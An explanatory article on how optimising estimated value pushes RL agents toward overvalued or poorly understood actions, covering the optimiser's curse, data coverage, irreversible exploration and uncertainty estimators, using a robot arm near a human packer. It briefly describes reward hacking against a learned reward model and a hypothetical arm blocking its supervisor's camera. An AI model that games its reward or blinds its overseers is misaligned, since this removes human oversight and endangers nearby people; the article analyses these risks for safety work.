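# Does optimisation drive AI agents into situations they do not understand, and how should limits on their knowledge constrain them?

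## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions from the scores those decisions earn. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. They do not tell the agent what to do in each situation; training shifts its behaviour in whatever direction raises the score. But the score is usually an estimate, and estimates tend to be worst where data are scarce. An agent that maximises an estimated score may therefore come to favour actions that look good only because little is known about them. This could do much more harm near people than in a video game, and some researchers now doubt that maximising a score is the right way to think about agents that operate near people at all.

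### A robot beside a packing bench

Suppose a robot arm carries boxes from a shelf to a bench, where a person packs them. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a common safety arrangement for such cases, in which the robot moves at normal speed while the person is elsewhere and slows to a percentage of that speed when the person enters the shared area.

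*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes the learning loop. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which for the arm would include its joint angles and the positions of the box and the person. The agent then selects an action, here a motor command. It receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. Suppose the arm earns 1 for each box it delivers and loses 50 if it strikes the person. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

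Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γ puts more weight on immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The choice of γ matters for safety. With γ at 0.9, a collision fifty steps after the action that made it unavoidable counts for about 0.26 in the total, roughly a quarter of the reward for delivering one box now. With γ at 0.99, the same collision counts for about 30.

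The value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward from that point onwards. The agent only ever has an estimate of the true value, which it builds from the data it happens to receive.

### What the arm lacks evidence about

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. For example, the person at the bench sometimes reaches across for tape without warning, and years of recordings would show how often this happens but not whether it will happen in the next second. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Nobody has ever recorded what the person does when a box falls, so uncertainty about that is epistemic. The terms mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge", according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which also reasonably criticises researchers for attaching several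 different mathematical quantities to each.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a camera on the packer's hands might reveal the reach for the tape half a second early. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that the border also depends on which class of models one is willing to consider. Anyone who bases an agent's limits on its epistemic uncertainty has therefore already made some choices about sensors and models, whether or not they wrote them down.

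Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink as a dataset grows. In Young's construction, adapted here to the arm, a safety scanner either works behind the bench or fails there, with equal odds, and all the logs come from in front of the bench, where the fault makes no difference. Even a million hours of these logs leave the odds at exactly one half, but a single test behind the bench would show whether the scanner works there. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different source removes. A single uncertainty score does not separate the two, so it cannot show whether more logging or a different experiment is needed.

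Coverage is how well the available data represent the states and actions a policy would reach. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) measures it with a ratio:

C = max over all (s, a) of μ_policy(s, a) / μ_data(s, a)

The numerator is how often the policy would visit state s and take action a, and the denominator is how often that pair appears in the data. If a new policy would reach over the bench in 2% of steps, and the logs contain such reaches in 0.01% of steps, the ratio is 200. If the logs contain none, the ratio is infinite, and Steier notes that reliable improvement from the data alone is then impossible without further assumptions. Logs that cover one policy well can barely cover another that departs further from the logged behaviour. Covering every possible policy is usually infeasible. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of Go,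 where almost every position is reached by some policy.

An epistemic boundary is a limit on where or how an agent may act, set by how much is known there. *SEVI* (2026) describes one. Its robot learns a manipulation task on real hardware while a second predictor estimates the risk of a safety violation and the epistemic uncertainty. When the robot attempts an unsafe insertion and either number rises, a recovery policy takes over. This policy is a fallback, meaning an action or controller that people trust to be safe when the agent may not act on its own choice. The slow zone around the packing bench is a different kind of limit, since it depends only on where the person stands. An epistemic boundary would also stop the arm from making a motion in an empty room if there were no evidence about that motion, and would relax as evidence came in.

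### The claim

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*, Tanwisuth and Leja suggest that optimisation may be "an inadequate lens for safety-critical deployments". They argue that the difficulty in such deployments is to recognise the boundaries where "confident action risks unsafe amplification of uncertainty". They propose that the agent abstain when its decision margin, the lead of its best action over the alternatives, is small.

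They state this as a proposal. They invite others to work out whether the obstacles are technical barriers that engineers can get over or limits that call for theory beyond optimisation. Before anyone can do that, "amplification of uncertainty" needs pinning down, because it can mean at least three things:

- Overestimation: the optimiser puts too high a value on the action it selects.
- Thin data: the policy visits states that have less data behind them.
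- Added uncertainty: acting leaves the agent, or the people overseeing it, more uncertain than before.

Thin data and overestimation can occur separately, but people understandably confuse them because they can also occur together. Stanford's lecture notes *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describe the usual failure when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Value estimates are inaccurate for actions the data cover poorly, and training selects actions with high estimates, so the selected actions may be both unfamiliar and overvalued.

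An agent can overestimate an option even when it has as much data on that option as on any other. Suppose the arm can choose among twenty grips, each with a true success rate of 80%, and engineers have tested each grip ten times. There is about a 90% chance that at least one grip has a perfect record. If one does, an agent that picks the grip with the best record will expect never to drop a box, but will drop about one in five. Every further use of that grip makes its true success rate clearer. The next section discusses this effect, called the optimiser's curse.

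An agent may seek out states only because its data on them is thin. *SOMBRL* (2025) describes an agent that learns to predict how its environment responds, plans with the average prediction, and adds a bonus to the reward for epistemic uncertainty. When the bonus has zero weight, the agent only pursues the task. As the weight grows without limit, the task reward stops affecting the agent's choices and it only explores. At that extreme, it seeks out the states it has the least evidence about, but it has no estimate of task reward to inflate, and the data it records there improves its predictions.

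Added uncertainty is the oddest of the three, since we expect observations to inform us. In a small counterexample from Young, a light above the bench signals whether the person is there. The person is there half the time, and the wiring is equally likely to be correct or reversed. Before anyone looks at the light, knowing the wiring would not help predict whether the person is there, so none of the uncertainty about the person is epistemic. Afterwards the odds are still even, but knowing the wiring would settle the question, so the full bit of uncertainty is epistemic.

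This is a rather weak argument for alarm, because total uncertainty about the person has not changed. Observing a fixed fact cannot, on average, make a correct reasoner more uncertain about it overall, but acting can increase uncertainty because it changes the facts. For example, the arm might park a loaded pallet in front of the camera that its supervisor uses to watch the walkway. The arm has done this thousands of times and estimates the time saved accurately, so neither thin data nor overestimation is involved, but the supervisor can no longer tell whether anyone is in the walkway.

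Evidence for one of these effects is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. The position paper's title limits its setting to one-shot decisions, in which an agent chooses once. Because the agent has no later states to enter, overestimation seems the most natural reading there, although the word "amplification" suggests added uncertainty.

### Why not just go and look?

A reader with some experience of learning systems will probably object that when an agent visits a state it knows little about, it collects data about that state, which should reduce its uncertainty.

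Optimisation often drives AI agents into situations they do not understand. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) borrows the term "epistemic action" from Kirsh and Maglio, who used it in 1994 for things people do to understand a situation better, such as turning an unfamiliar object to see its other side. The paper recommends that agents judge whether their evidence is ready for a decision and gather more if it isn't. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, use epistemic uncertainty to guide where an agent explores. They prove nearly optimal bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in a stated class.

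Even Young's result supports the objection. In a noisy version of the two-location problem, where each informative observation is wrong 10% of the time, epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (one bit is 0.693 nats) however much data the agent collects from the familiar location. Ten observations from the unfamiliar location reduce it to 0.006 or less. Ordinary work supplies these observations slowly. If one trip in ten thousand happens to go behind the bench, the arm needs on the order of ten thousand trips to learn much. An agent that stays strictly inside what it knows may therefore never learn things that one short trip would have taught it.

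The argument fails when harm cannot be reversed. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, the agent cannot know which is which until it tries one, and by then it is too late to use the answer.

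When failure is irreversible, an untried action needs a much higher chance of success to be worth trying. Suppose the arm receives a steady reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so its discounted future reward totals 100. An untried motion might raise the reward to 1.1 per step, a total gain of 10. If failure loses only one step's reward, the motion is worth trying when its chance of success is above about 9%. If failure ends all future reward, the loss is 100 and the chance must be above about 91%. Even this calculation counts an injury to a packer only as lost box deliveries.

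According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Some of this work builds the assumption into its measure of success by comparing the agent only with the best behaviour available from its current situation. An agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, then counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The case for exploring is sound where someone can reset the arm and try again, but applying it to the packing bench requires an argument that failures there are recoverable.

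### Four ways to train the arm

How much any of this matters depends on where the agent's estimates come from.

In live interaction, also called online learning, the arm moves boxes, records what happens and updates its policy as it goes. If it overvalues a motion, it will try the motion and see the result, so errors tend to get corrected, though only by accepting whatever time or damage the trial involves. Methods for this setting often use optimism, which means valuing an uncertain option near the high end of what the evidence allows, so that the agent tries it.

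Hospitals and car makers can rarely run an unproven policy, because doing so is risky or expensive. Che describes the alternative, offline learning, which uses only fixed data. The arm would learn from last year's logs and touch nothing until training ends. Training is then safe, but if the arm overvalues a motion, no new data will correct the error. The main limit is the data's coverage. In Steier's example, five features are enough to describe the problem, yet a coverage ratio of 10,000 still leaves the guarantee meaningless. The standard defence is pessimism, which means valuing an uncertain option near the low end of what the evidence allows.

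The arm could also practise in simulation. A learned model, or world model, is fitted to data to predict how the environment responds to actions, and an agent can practise in it millions of times without hurting anybody. The danger is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well because of the model's errors and does worse in reality. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (2025) examines how fragile a policy's apparent superiority is by searching for the model statistically closest to the learned one under which a different policy would be best. Better-trained models required a larger departure before a different policy became best. This is encouraging about good models, but it gives no assurance about motions absent from the training data.

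In the remaining setting, the agent lacks a different kind of knowledge, namely how people would judge its behaviour. Some goals are hard to write as a formula, such as a handover that feels comfortable to the packer or a helpful answer from a chatbot. Developers then ask people to compare examples and fit a reward model to their judgements. This model predicts how good an output is, and the agent maximises the prediction. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists reward hacking and overoptimisation among the problems of this approach. The arm may have excellent data on how its joints move and still find a brisk style of handover that the reward model scores highly but no rater ever saw. Live practice alone will not expose the mistake, because the same reward model scores every attempt. Somebody has to ask the packer whether the handover is comfortable.

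## When maximising an estimate leads to the least understood options

If a robot arm picks the grip with the best test record, that record will usually overstate how well the grip works, even if engineers have tested every grip equally often. But equal testing doesn't bias the choice towards poorly understood grips. Maximising favours unfamiliar options only if some estimates are much noisier than others and the agent doesn't adjust for the noise. Otherwise, it may not favour them at all, and may even favour familiar ones.

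### The optimiser's curse

This overestimate gets its name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They wrote for analysts who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one, but their argument applies to anything that selects options by their estimated value.

Write μᵢ for the true value of option i and Vᵢ for its estimate. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, so that if someone repeated the measurement many times, Vᵢ would average out at μᵢ. Let s be the option with the highest estimate, which the agent selects, and let b be the option with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that fits on one line:

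V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than s. Measurement errors don't affect which option is b, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the agent overestimates its choice, therefore averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if errors sometimes raise another option's estimate above b's. The errors need not be normally distributed, independent or equal in size.

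In Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It then grows slowly, to about 2.5 with a hundred options and 3.2 with a thousand.

An agent overestimates its choice less when one option is clearly best, though the reduction is smaller than the original paper suggested. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in a case with three evenly spaced options. When the gap between neighbouring options equals one standard deviation of the error, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. Doubling the gap reduces the average overestimate to 0.21. Ben-Haim's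 notes, written twelve years after the correction, still give the old numbers.

Errors shared across options also weaken the effect. Suppose two grips are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. A miscalibrated sensor that adds the same amount to every grip's score makes all the scores wrong but doesn't change which grip scores highest.

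### A hundred options, ten of them poorly known

Suppose the arm has a hundred ways to move a box, and each has a true value of 0 relative to its usual routine. It has used ninety of them often, so the errors in its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 0.1. It has hardly tried the other ten, so the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0. Every estimate is unbiased, and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

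The highest of the ninety familiar estimates averages about 0.25, so a familiar option ranks first only if all ten unfamiliar estimates fall below roughly that level. Each has about a 60% chance of doing so, and the chance that all ten do is about 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The top estimate therefore comes from one of the ten unfamiliar options in over 99% of cases. The top estimate averages about 1.5, even though the option is worth 0.

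The arm loses nothing by this, because every option is worth the same. Gelman (2026), in a post also called *The optimizer's curse*, argues more generally that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. If the errors are all the same size and nothing distinguished the options beforehand, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Unequal errors can also make the decision bad. If one familiar option were truly worth 0.5, five times its own error, the arm would still pass it over about 97% of the time, nearly always for an unfamiliar option worth 0.

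The same problem can arise when options differ in true value. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated thirty charities whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. Half had estimation errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives, and the other, speculative half had errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and about 70% of the time this was the wrong group to pick from. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

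### What a correct prior changes

An agent doesn't have to take its estimates at face value. It can start from a prior, a probability distribution over an option's true value before any data on that option arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution, and the average of that distribution is the posterior mean. If everything is normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

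m = αV + (1 − α)m₀, with α = 1 / (1 + σ²/τ²)

Here m₀ is the prior mean, τ is the prior standard deviation (how much true values vary between options), and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. The noisier the estimate, the further this formula moves it towards the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by posterior mean. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the possible errors for a given true value, but the agent has to infer the true value from the estimate. The posterior mean is the average true value across all the situations that would have produced the same data. This holds for every option at once, so it also holds for whichever option the agent selects after looking at the data. If the arm selects options with a posterior mean of 1.2, they will be worth 1.2 on average.

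A correct prior also changes which options are chosen. Consider a variant of the example with the same ninety familiar and ten unfamiliar options, in which the true values vary with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the arm has a prior that matches.

| | 90 familiar options | 10 unfamiliar options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error (σ) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight on the estimate (α) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
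| Spread of the raw estimates | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Spread of the posterior means | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| How often the top raw estimate is in this group | 64% | 36% |
| How often the top posterior mean is in this group | 99% | 1% |

The spread of the posterior means is τ²/√(τ² + σ²), which falls as the error grows, so noise makes posterior means less extreme even though it makes raw estimates more extreme. An arm that maximises raw estimates picks from the unfamiliar tenth of its options more than a third of the time, while one that maximises posterior means hardly ever does. The second arm also chooses better options on average. When an unfamiliar option has the highest raw estimate, that estimate averages about 3.0 and the option's true value about 1.5, while the best familiar option is usually worth more than 2.

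Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, found the same reversal in maps that highlight the counties with the most radon in people's homes, a problem that involves no agent. Surveyors had measured between 1 and 261 homes per county, and Gelman and Price assumed that true radon levels were unrelated to the number of homes measured. If a map highlights the top tenth of counties by raw average, their formulas give a county with one measurement a 20% chance of being highlighted and a county with a hundred measurements a 7% chance. If the map uses posterior means instead, the chances are about 2% and 13%. That map is also misleading, because it makes counties with little data look more ordinary than they are.

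Highlighting counties by a single random draw from each county's posterior favours neither group. An arm that chose this way would pick one of its ten unfamiliar options 10% of the time, which is their share of all its options.

The claim that Bayesian agents prefer what they know holds only if the familiar and unfamiliar options have the same prior mean and spread. Suppose the unfamiliar motions vary more, with a standard deviation of 2. Their posterior means then have a standard deviation of about 1.8, and a perfectly calibrated arm will choose them more often than not. It will be right to do so, because its estimates are still correct on average. So an agent's choice of an option it knew little about isn't enough to show that it fell for the optimiser's curse.

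### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee covers only agents whose priors are correct. When all hundred options are worth 0, as in the earlier example, the arm's prior standard deviation of 1 is far too large. The arm halves its estimates for the unfamiliar options, which is too small a correction. It still chooses one of the ten unfamiliar options more than 97% of the time, and it overestimates the value of its choice by about 0.77.

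Too narrow a prior causes the opposite problem. If true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 but the arm's prior uses 0.3, each unfamiliar estimate gets a weight of only 0.08. An unfamiliar motion that is truly worth 3 then has a posterior mean of about 0.25, so the arm does not try it. This mistake can last a long time because the arm collects no data on the motion.

The prior mean matters most where there are no data, because the posterior mean then equals the prior mean. If a programmer sets the starting value of every untried action to 5, and good actions return only 1, the agent will go through the untried actions until it learns that they are worth less than 5. Programmers sometimes choose such optimistic values on purpose.

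Many learning agents have no explicit prior. A neural network that predicts values will output some number for an action unlike anything in its training data, but nothing guarantees that the number is close to a posterior mean. Even with an explicit prior, someone has to choose its spread. Shrinkage worked well in titotal's charity simulation, where the corrected ranking picked a well-studied charity 90% of the time and the right group 75% of the time, but titotal wrote the simulation and so knew the true spread. In practice, the observed spread mixes real differences with errors. Treating correlated errors as independent leads to too much correction, as does shrinking an estimate that somebody has already discounted for the same doubt.

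Ben-Haim makes a similar complaint about where the probabilities are supposed to come from, and prefers a rule that needs no prior. The decision-maker states the lowest acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its typical error, while still meeting that requirement. For a single option, this robustness is:

(estimate − requirement) / typical error

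In the first example, the best familiar option has an estimate of 0.25 and a typical error of 0.1, and the best unfamiliar one has an estimate of 1.54 and a typical error of 1. If the requirement is 0, their scores are 2.5 and 1.54, so the agent chooses the familiar option. If the requirement is 0.2, the scores are 0.5 and 1.34, so it chooses the unfamiliar one. The choice switches at a requirement of about 0.11. This rule therefore protects against the curse only if the person setting the requirement keeps it low relative to what the familiar options can deliver.

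### Estimates built on other estimates

The arm's decisions usually come in sequences, and errors in one can spread to others. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the arm takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

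The update uses the maximum because the agent will choose the best action when it reaches s′. But the agent has only estimates of those actions' values, and the maximum of several unbiased estimates is too high on average. The theorem above therefore applies to every update.

Suppose a left turn takes the arm to a station with all hundred options from the first example, and a right turn takes it to one with only the ninety familiar options. The true value of everything is 0, but the highest estimate averages 1.54 at the left station and 0.25 at the right one. With γ at 0.99 and no reward for turning, Q-learning assigns about 1.52 to the left turn and 0.24 to the right. Even if the arm has turned left thousands of times and can predict exactly where that leads, the turn still gets a high estimate because of the ten options at the left station that the arm has hardly tried. A check that counts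 only how often the arm has taken its next action would miss this.

The overestimate can also build up. If every maximum along the way is too high by δ, the bias b in the Q-values settles where b = γ(b + δ), which gives:

b = γδ / (1 − γ)

With three equally good actions per state and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, δ is 0.085. The accumulated bias is then about 0.8 when γ is 0.9, and 8.4 when γ is 0.99. This calculation assumes that errors of the same size persist in every state, which is harsher than most training. A bias that is equal everywhere does not change the ranking of actions, although it would badly mislead an engineer who read the Q-values as a forecast. The arm's behaviour changes only when the bias is uneven. Uneven bias may come from sparse data or from the number of actions available, since a state with ten equally noisy actions looks better than a state with three.

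More experience can remove the problem. Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its updates at a suitable rate. An agent confined to a fixed dataset cannot keep trying every action. A common modification, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. It uses one set to pick the next action and the other to value it, so an overestimate in the first set does not inflate the value. This removes the upward bias when the two sets of errors are independent, but it does not supply missing data.

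### Planning with a learned model

Some agents compare whole plans before acting. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent for simulated driving. Every tenth of a second, its planner uses a learned model to predict the outcomes of 135 candidate sequences of steering and acceleration commands, each covering the next 1.6 seconds. It scores the sequences, searches again around the best, and carries out the first command of the resulting plan.

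J(a) is the score the model predicts for plan a, and J\*(a) is the score the plan would earn on the real road. The model's error is e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a). The planner chooses â, the plan with the highest predicted score, while a\* is the plan with the highest true score. The regret is the true score lost by choosing â instead of a\*, which is J\*(a\*) − J\*(â).

Qu and colleagues prove two propositions about it. The more general one bounds the regret by the model's error at just two plans:

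0 ≤ J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*) ≤ |e(â)| + |e(a\*)|

To see why, substitute the definition of the error and rearrange:

J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) = [e(â) − e(a\*)] − [J(â) − J(a\*)]

The last bracket cannot be negative, because the planner chose the plan with the highest predicted score. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger.

Suppose the model scores the chosen plan at 12 when it is worth 7, and the best plan at 10 when it is worth 9. The errors are +5 and +1, and the regret is 2, within the bound of 4. Regret can also arise without any overestimate. If the model scores the chosen plan correctly at 7 but underestimates the best plan, scoring it at 4 instead of 9, the regret is again 2. Adding the same error to both plans causes no regret.

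The other proposition is a version of the optimiser's curse. It assumes that the set of plans and their true scores are fixed, and that the model is unbiased for each plan, averaging over the randomness in its training. The expected error at the best plan is then zero, so taking averages in the first bound gives:

E[e(â)] ≥ E[J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] ≥ 0

On average, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by choosing it. This adds to Smith and Winkler's result by relating the disappointment to the loss from the decision. The disappointment can be much larger than the loss, as in the example of the hundred options that are all worth 0.

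Although the bound depends on only two plans, the best one and the one the planner chooses, in practice engineers need a model that is accurate for any plan the search might choose. They don't know which plan is best, and they only learn which one the planner will choose after it has searched.

Qu and colleagues remark that maximisation draws the planner towards plans the model overestimates, and that the training data typically do not cover these plans. This is plausible, but it is an observation about models and does not follow from the proofs, because the propositions contain nothing about coverage. If a model gave unfamiliar manoeuvres very low scores, the planner would avoid them and the bound would still hold.

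More computing power does not solve the problem either. Qu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the score, their search finds the plan the model scores highest as the number of samples grows without limit. Any regret that remains at that limit comes from the model's errors. They acknowledge that 135 candidates in a 32-dimensional space are far from this limit. To improve the data, they stage failures in simulation, have an expert policy label what the driver should have done, and then keep training the model on the situations its own planner reaches.

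### Predicting which way an agent will lean

Someone judging an agent can learn a lot by asking four questions. The answers indicate which way the agent is likely to drift, but measurements of its actual behaviour have to confirm this.

1. **Does the agent shrink its estimates towards a prior?** A good way to find out is to look at the value it assigns to an action with no data behind it. If that value is higher than the value of ordinary, well-tested actions, expect the agent to go looking for untested ones. If it is lower, expect the agent to stay with what it knows, perhaps too much. Values that jump about from one untested action to the next suggest raw estimates, and the highest of them will attract the agent.

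2. **Does the error vary between options?** If all the errors are about the same size, the agent will overestimate its choice without leaning towards unfamiliar options. If they differ, compare them with the real differences in value. titotal points out that shrinkage depends on the ratio between the two, so a group of options with twice the error and twice the real variation deserves the same weight as before. In a sequential problem, the comparison has to include the states that the action leads to.

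3. **How wide is the search?** More candidates mean a larger overestimate, though similar plans often share errors, so a million of them may behave like far fewer. Whether a wider search also makes the outcome worse depends on the errors. If they are normal and equal in size, a higher estimate still indicates a better option on average. That breaks down when the errors are unequal. Among the hundred options whose true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, an option with a raw estimate of 3 is worth about 2.4 on average, and so is an option with a raw estimate of 4.5, because an estimate that high probably comes from the noisy group. Errors with long tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, can be worse still. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated fifty firms whose performance was the sum of skill and permanent luck, and replaced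 the worst tenth in every round. With long-tailed luck, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards the 50% it had started from. Developers see a similar rise and fall when they optimise language models too hard against a reward model.

4. **Does feedback correct the errors?** When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for every firm in every round, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even with long tails. Live interaction resembles this case, as long as failures are recoverable, while a fixed dataset or a learned model that nobody updates resembles permanent luck. Even then, developers can at least get an honest estimate of the finished policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, explain that a method which is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance becomes too optimistic once somebody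 has picked the policy to maximise its result. Scoring the policy on data that the optimiser never used removes this bias. It does not improve a bad policy, and if the policy differs a lot from the one that collected the data, few of the held-out records will be relevant and the estimate may be too noisy to settle anything.

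## Estimating what the agent does not know

The size of the arm's errors was known in the last section's examples. In practice, engineers have to estimate it, usually from the same limited data that caused the errors. They have five main ways of doing this, and all five can produce high confidence about something the agent has never encountered.

### How the estimators work

A Gaussian process is the most transparent. The engineer chooses how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the method works out how much each measurement reveals about a new point. If the variance is 1 before any data arrive, one measurement at distance d reduces it to

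1 − k(d)² / (1 + σ²), with k(d) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar. Suppose the arm has released a box from one height, ℓ is 10 cm and σ² is 0.01. The remaining variance is about 0.01 at that height, 0.64 at a height 10 cm away and almost exactly 1 at 30 cm. The formula does not include the measured outcome, so a surprising result leaves the variance unchanged unless the engineer refits ℓ. The time needed for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long.

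Simple Bayesian models allow similar exact calculations. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) fit a straight line to ten points and split the variance of each prediction into noise and uncertainty about the line, called epistemic variance. For squared error, the epistemic variance equals the expected extra loss compared with predicting from the true line. The noise in their example is so large that abstaining whenever total variance exceeds 2 would reject about 87% of typical inputs even with unlimited data, whereas a limit on epistemic variance alone would accept them all.

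Engineers can't calculate uncertainty exactly for most neural networks, so they usually estimate it with an ensemble. They train several networks on the same task, with different random starting weights or different subsets of the data, and measure the spread of their predictions. They hope the predictions will be similar where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. Training and running five networks takes roughly five times as much computation as one.

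Monte Carlo dropout produces a spread of predictions from a single network by repeating the prediction several times, each time switching off a randomly chosen share of the network's units. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each decision requires several passes through the network. The spread also depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses.

An evidential network outputs a prediction and its uncertainty in one pass. Shithil and Liu built *SEVI*, the robot system with a recovery policy, around such a network. The network predicts the risk of a safety violation as a mean m, and outputs three other numbers, ν, α and β, that describe the evidence for that prediction. The epistemic uncertainty is β / (ν(α − 1)). With β at 1 and α at 3, raising ν from 0.5 to 10 lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.05, much as extra examples would. The training loss rewards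 a good fit and penalises high evidence where the prediction is wrong. But engineers can compute that loss only for recorded actions, so the network's outputs for unrecorded actions are extrapolations.

Distance methods measure how far a new state lies from the training data, without using the model's predictions. They usually compare features that a network has extracted from an image, because a change of lighting can alter the raw pixels as much as a change of room. If the features leave out something important, very different scenes will appear close together. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, notes that such methods rank cases coherently but may lack a justified scale. In Hoarau's test on two overlapping clusters of points, a method based on distance from the cluster centres gave the highest uncertainty in the four corners of the plot, where errors were not consistently larger.

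The main advantage of evidential networks is speed. In the hardware test of *SEVI*, a risk estimate took 2.6 milliseconds with the evidential network, 4.2 with dropout and 8.2 with an ensemble. That robot chose an action every 100 milliseconds, so any of the three would have been fast enough. The difference matters more for a planner that scores hundreds of candidates before each move.

### Agreement without knowledge

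Suppose five networks predict the clearance, in centimetres, between the arm and the packer one second from now.

| Situation | Five predictions | Mean | Disagreement (standard deviation) | True clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual delivery | 30.1, 29.8, 30.0, 30.3, 29.8 | 30 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Reach behind the bench | 12, 31, 22, 40, 5 | 22 | 12.6 | 9 |
| Packer holding a long cardboard tube | 25.2, 24.9, 25.0, 25.1, 24.8 | 25 | 0.1 | 4 |

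The ensemble correctly shows uncertainty behind the bench, where it has little data and its predictions scatter, but it fails completely when the packer carries a tube. Nobody carried a tube in the logs, so all five networks learned to track the packer's hands and ignore what was in them. Their mean prediction is wrong by 21 cm, about 150 times the spread of their predictions, and that spread is even smaller than for a usual delivery.

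Statisticians split expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many trained models, and variance is the scatter around that average. Ensemble disagreement estimates only the variance. If the five networks are typical, the variance in the tube case is 0.02 and the squared bias is 441.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show the same failure without any unfamiliar object. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where the data have almost no noise. Regularisation, which keeps networks from fitting their data too closely, smoothed out the oscillations in every member network. The ensemble reported low epistemic uncertainty there and classified the error as noise. An engineer relying on those estimates would wrongly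 conclude that better knowledge could not reduce the error.

Even the variance may be incomplete. Comparing networks that differ only in their starting weights shows how much the training procedure affects the result, but not how much the result would change with another sample of data. Training each network on a different subset of the data captures some of that change, but not the effect of a tube that is missing from every subset.

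The problem is harder to fix when the model class is wrong. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, uncertainty about its slope shrinks as data accumulate, but the line stays wrong. In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes, had almost perfectly calibrated uncertainty on clusters that a straight boundary separates well. On a standard set of small photographs, it came second to last of the six methods the test was designed for.

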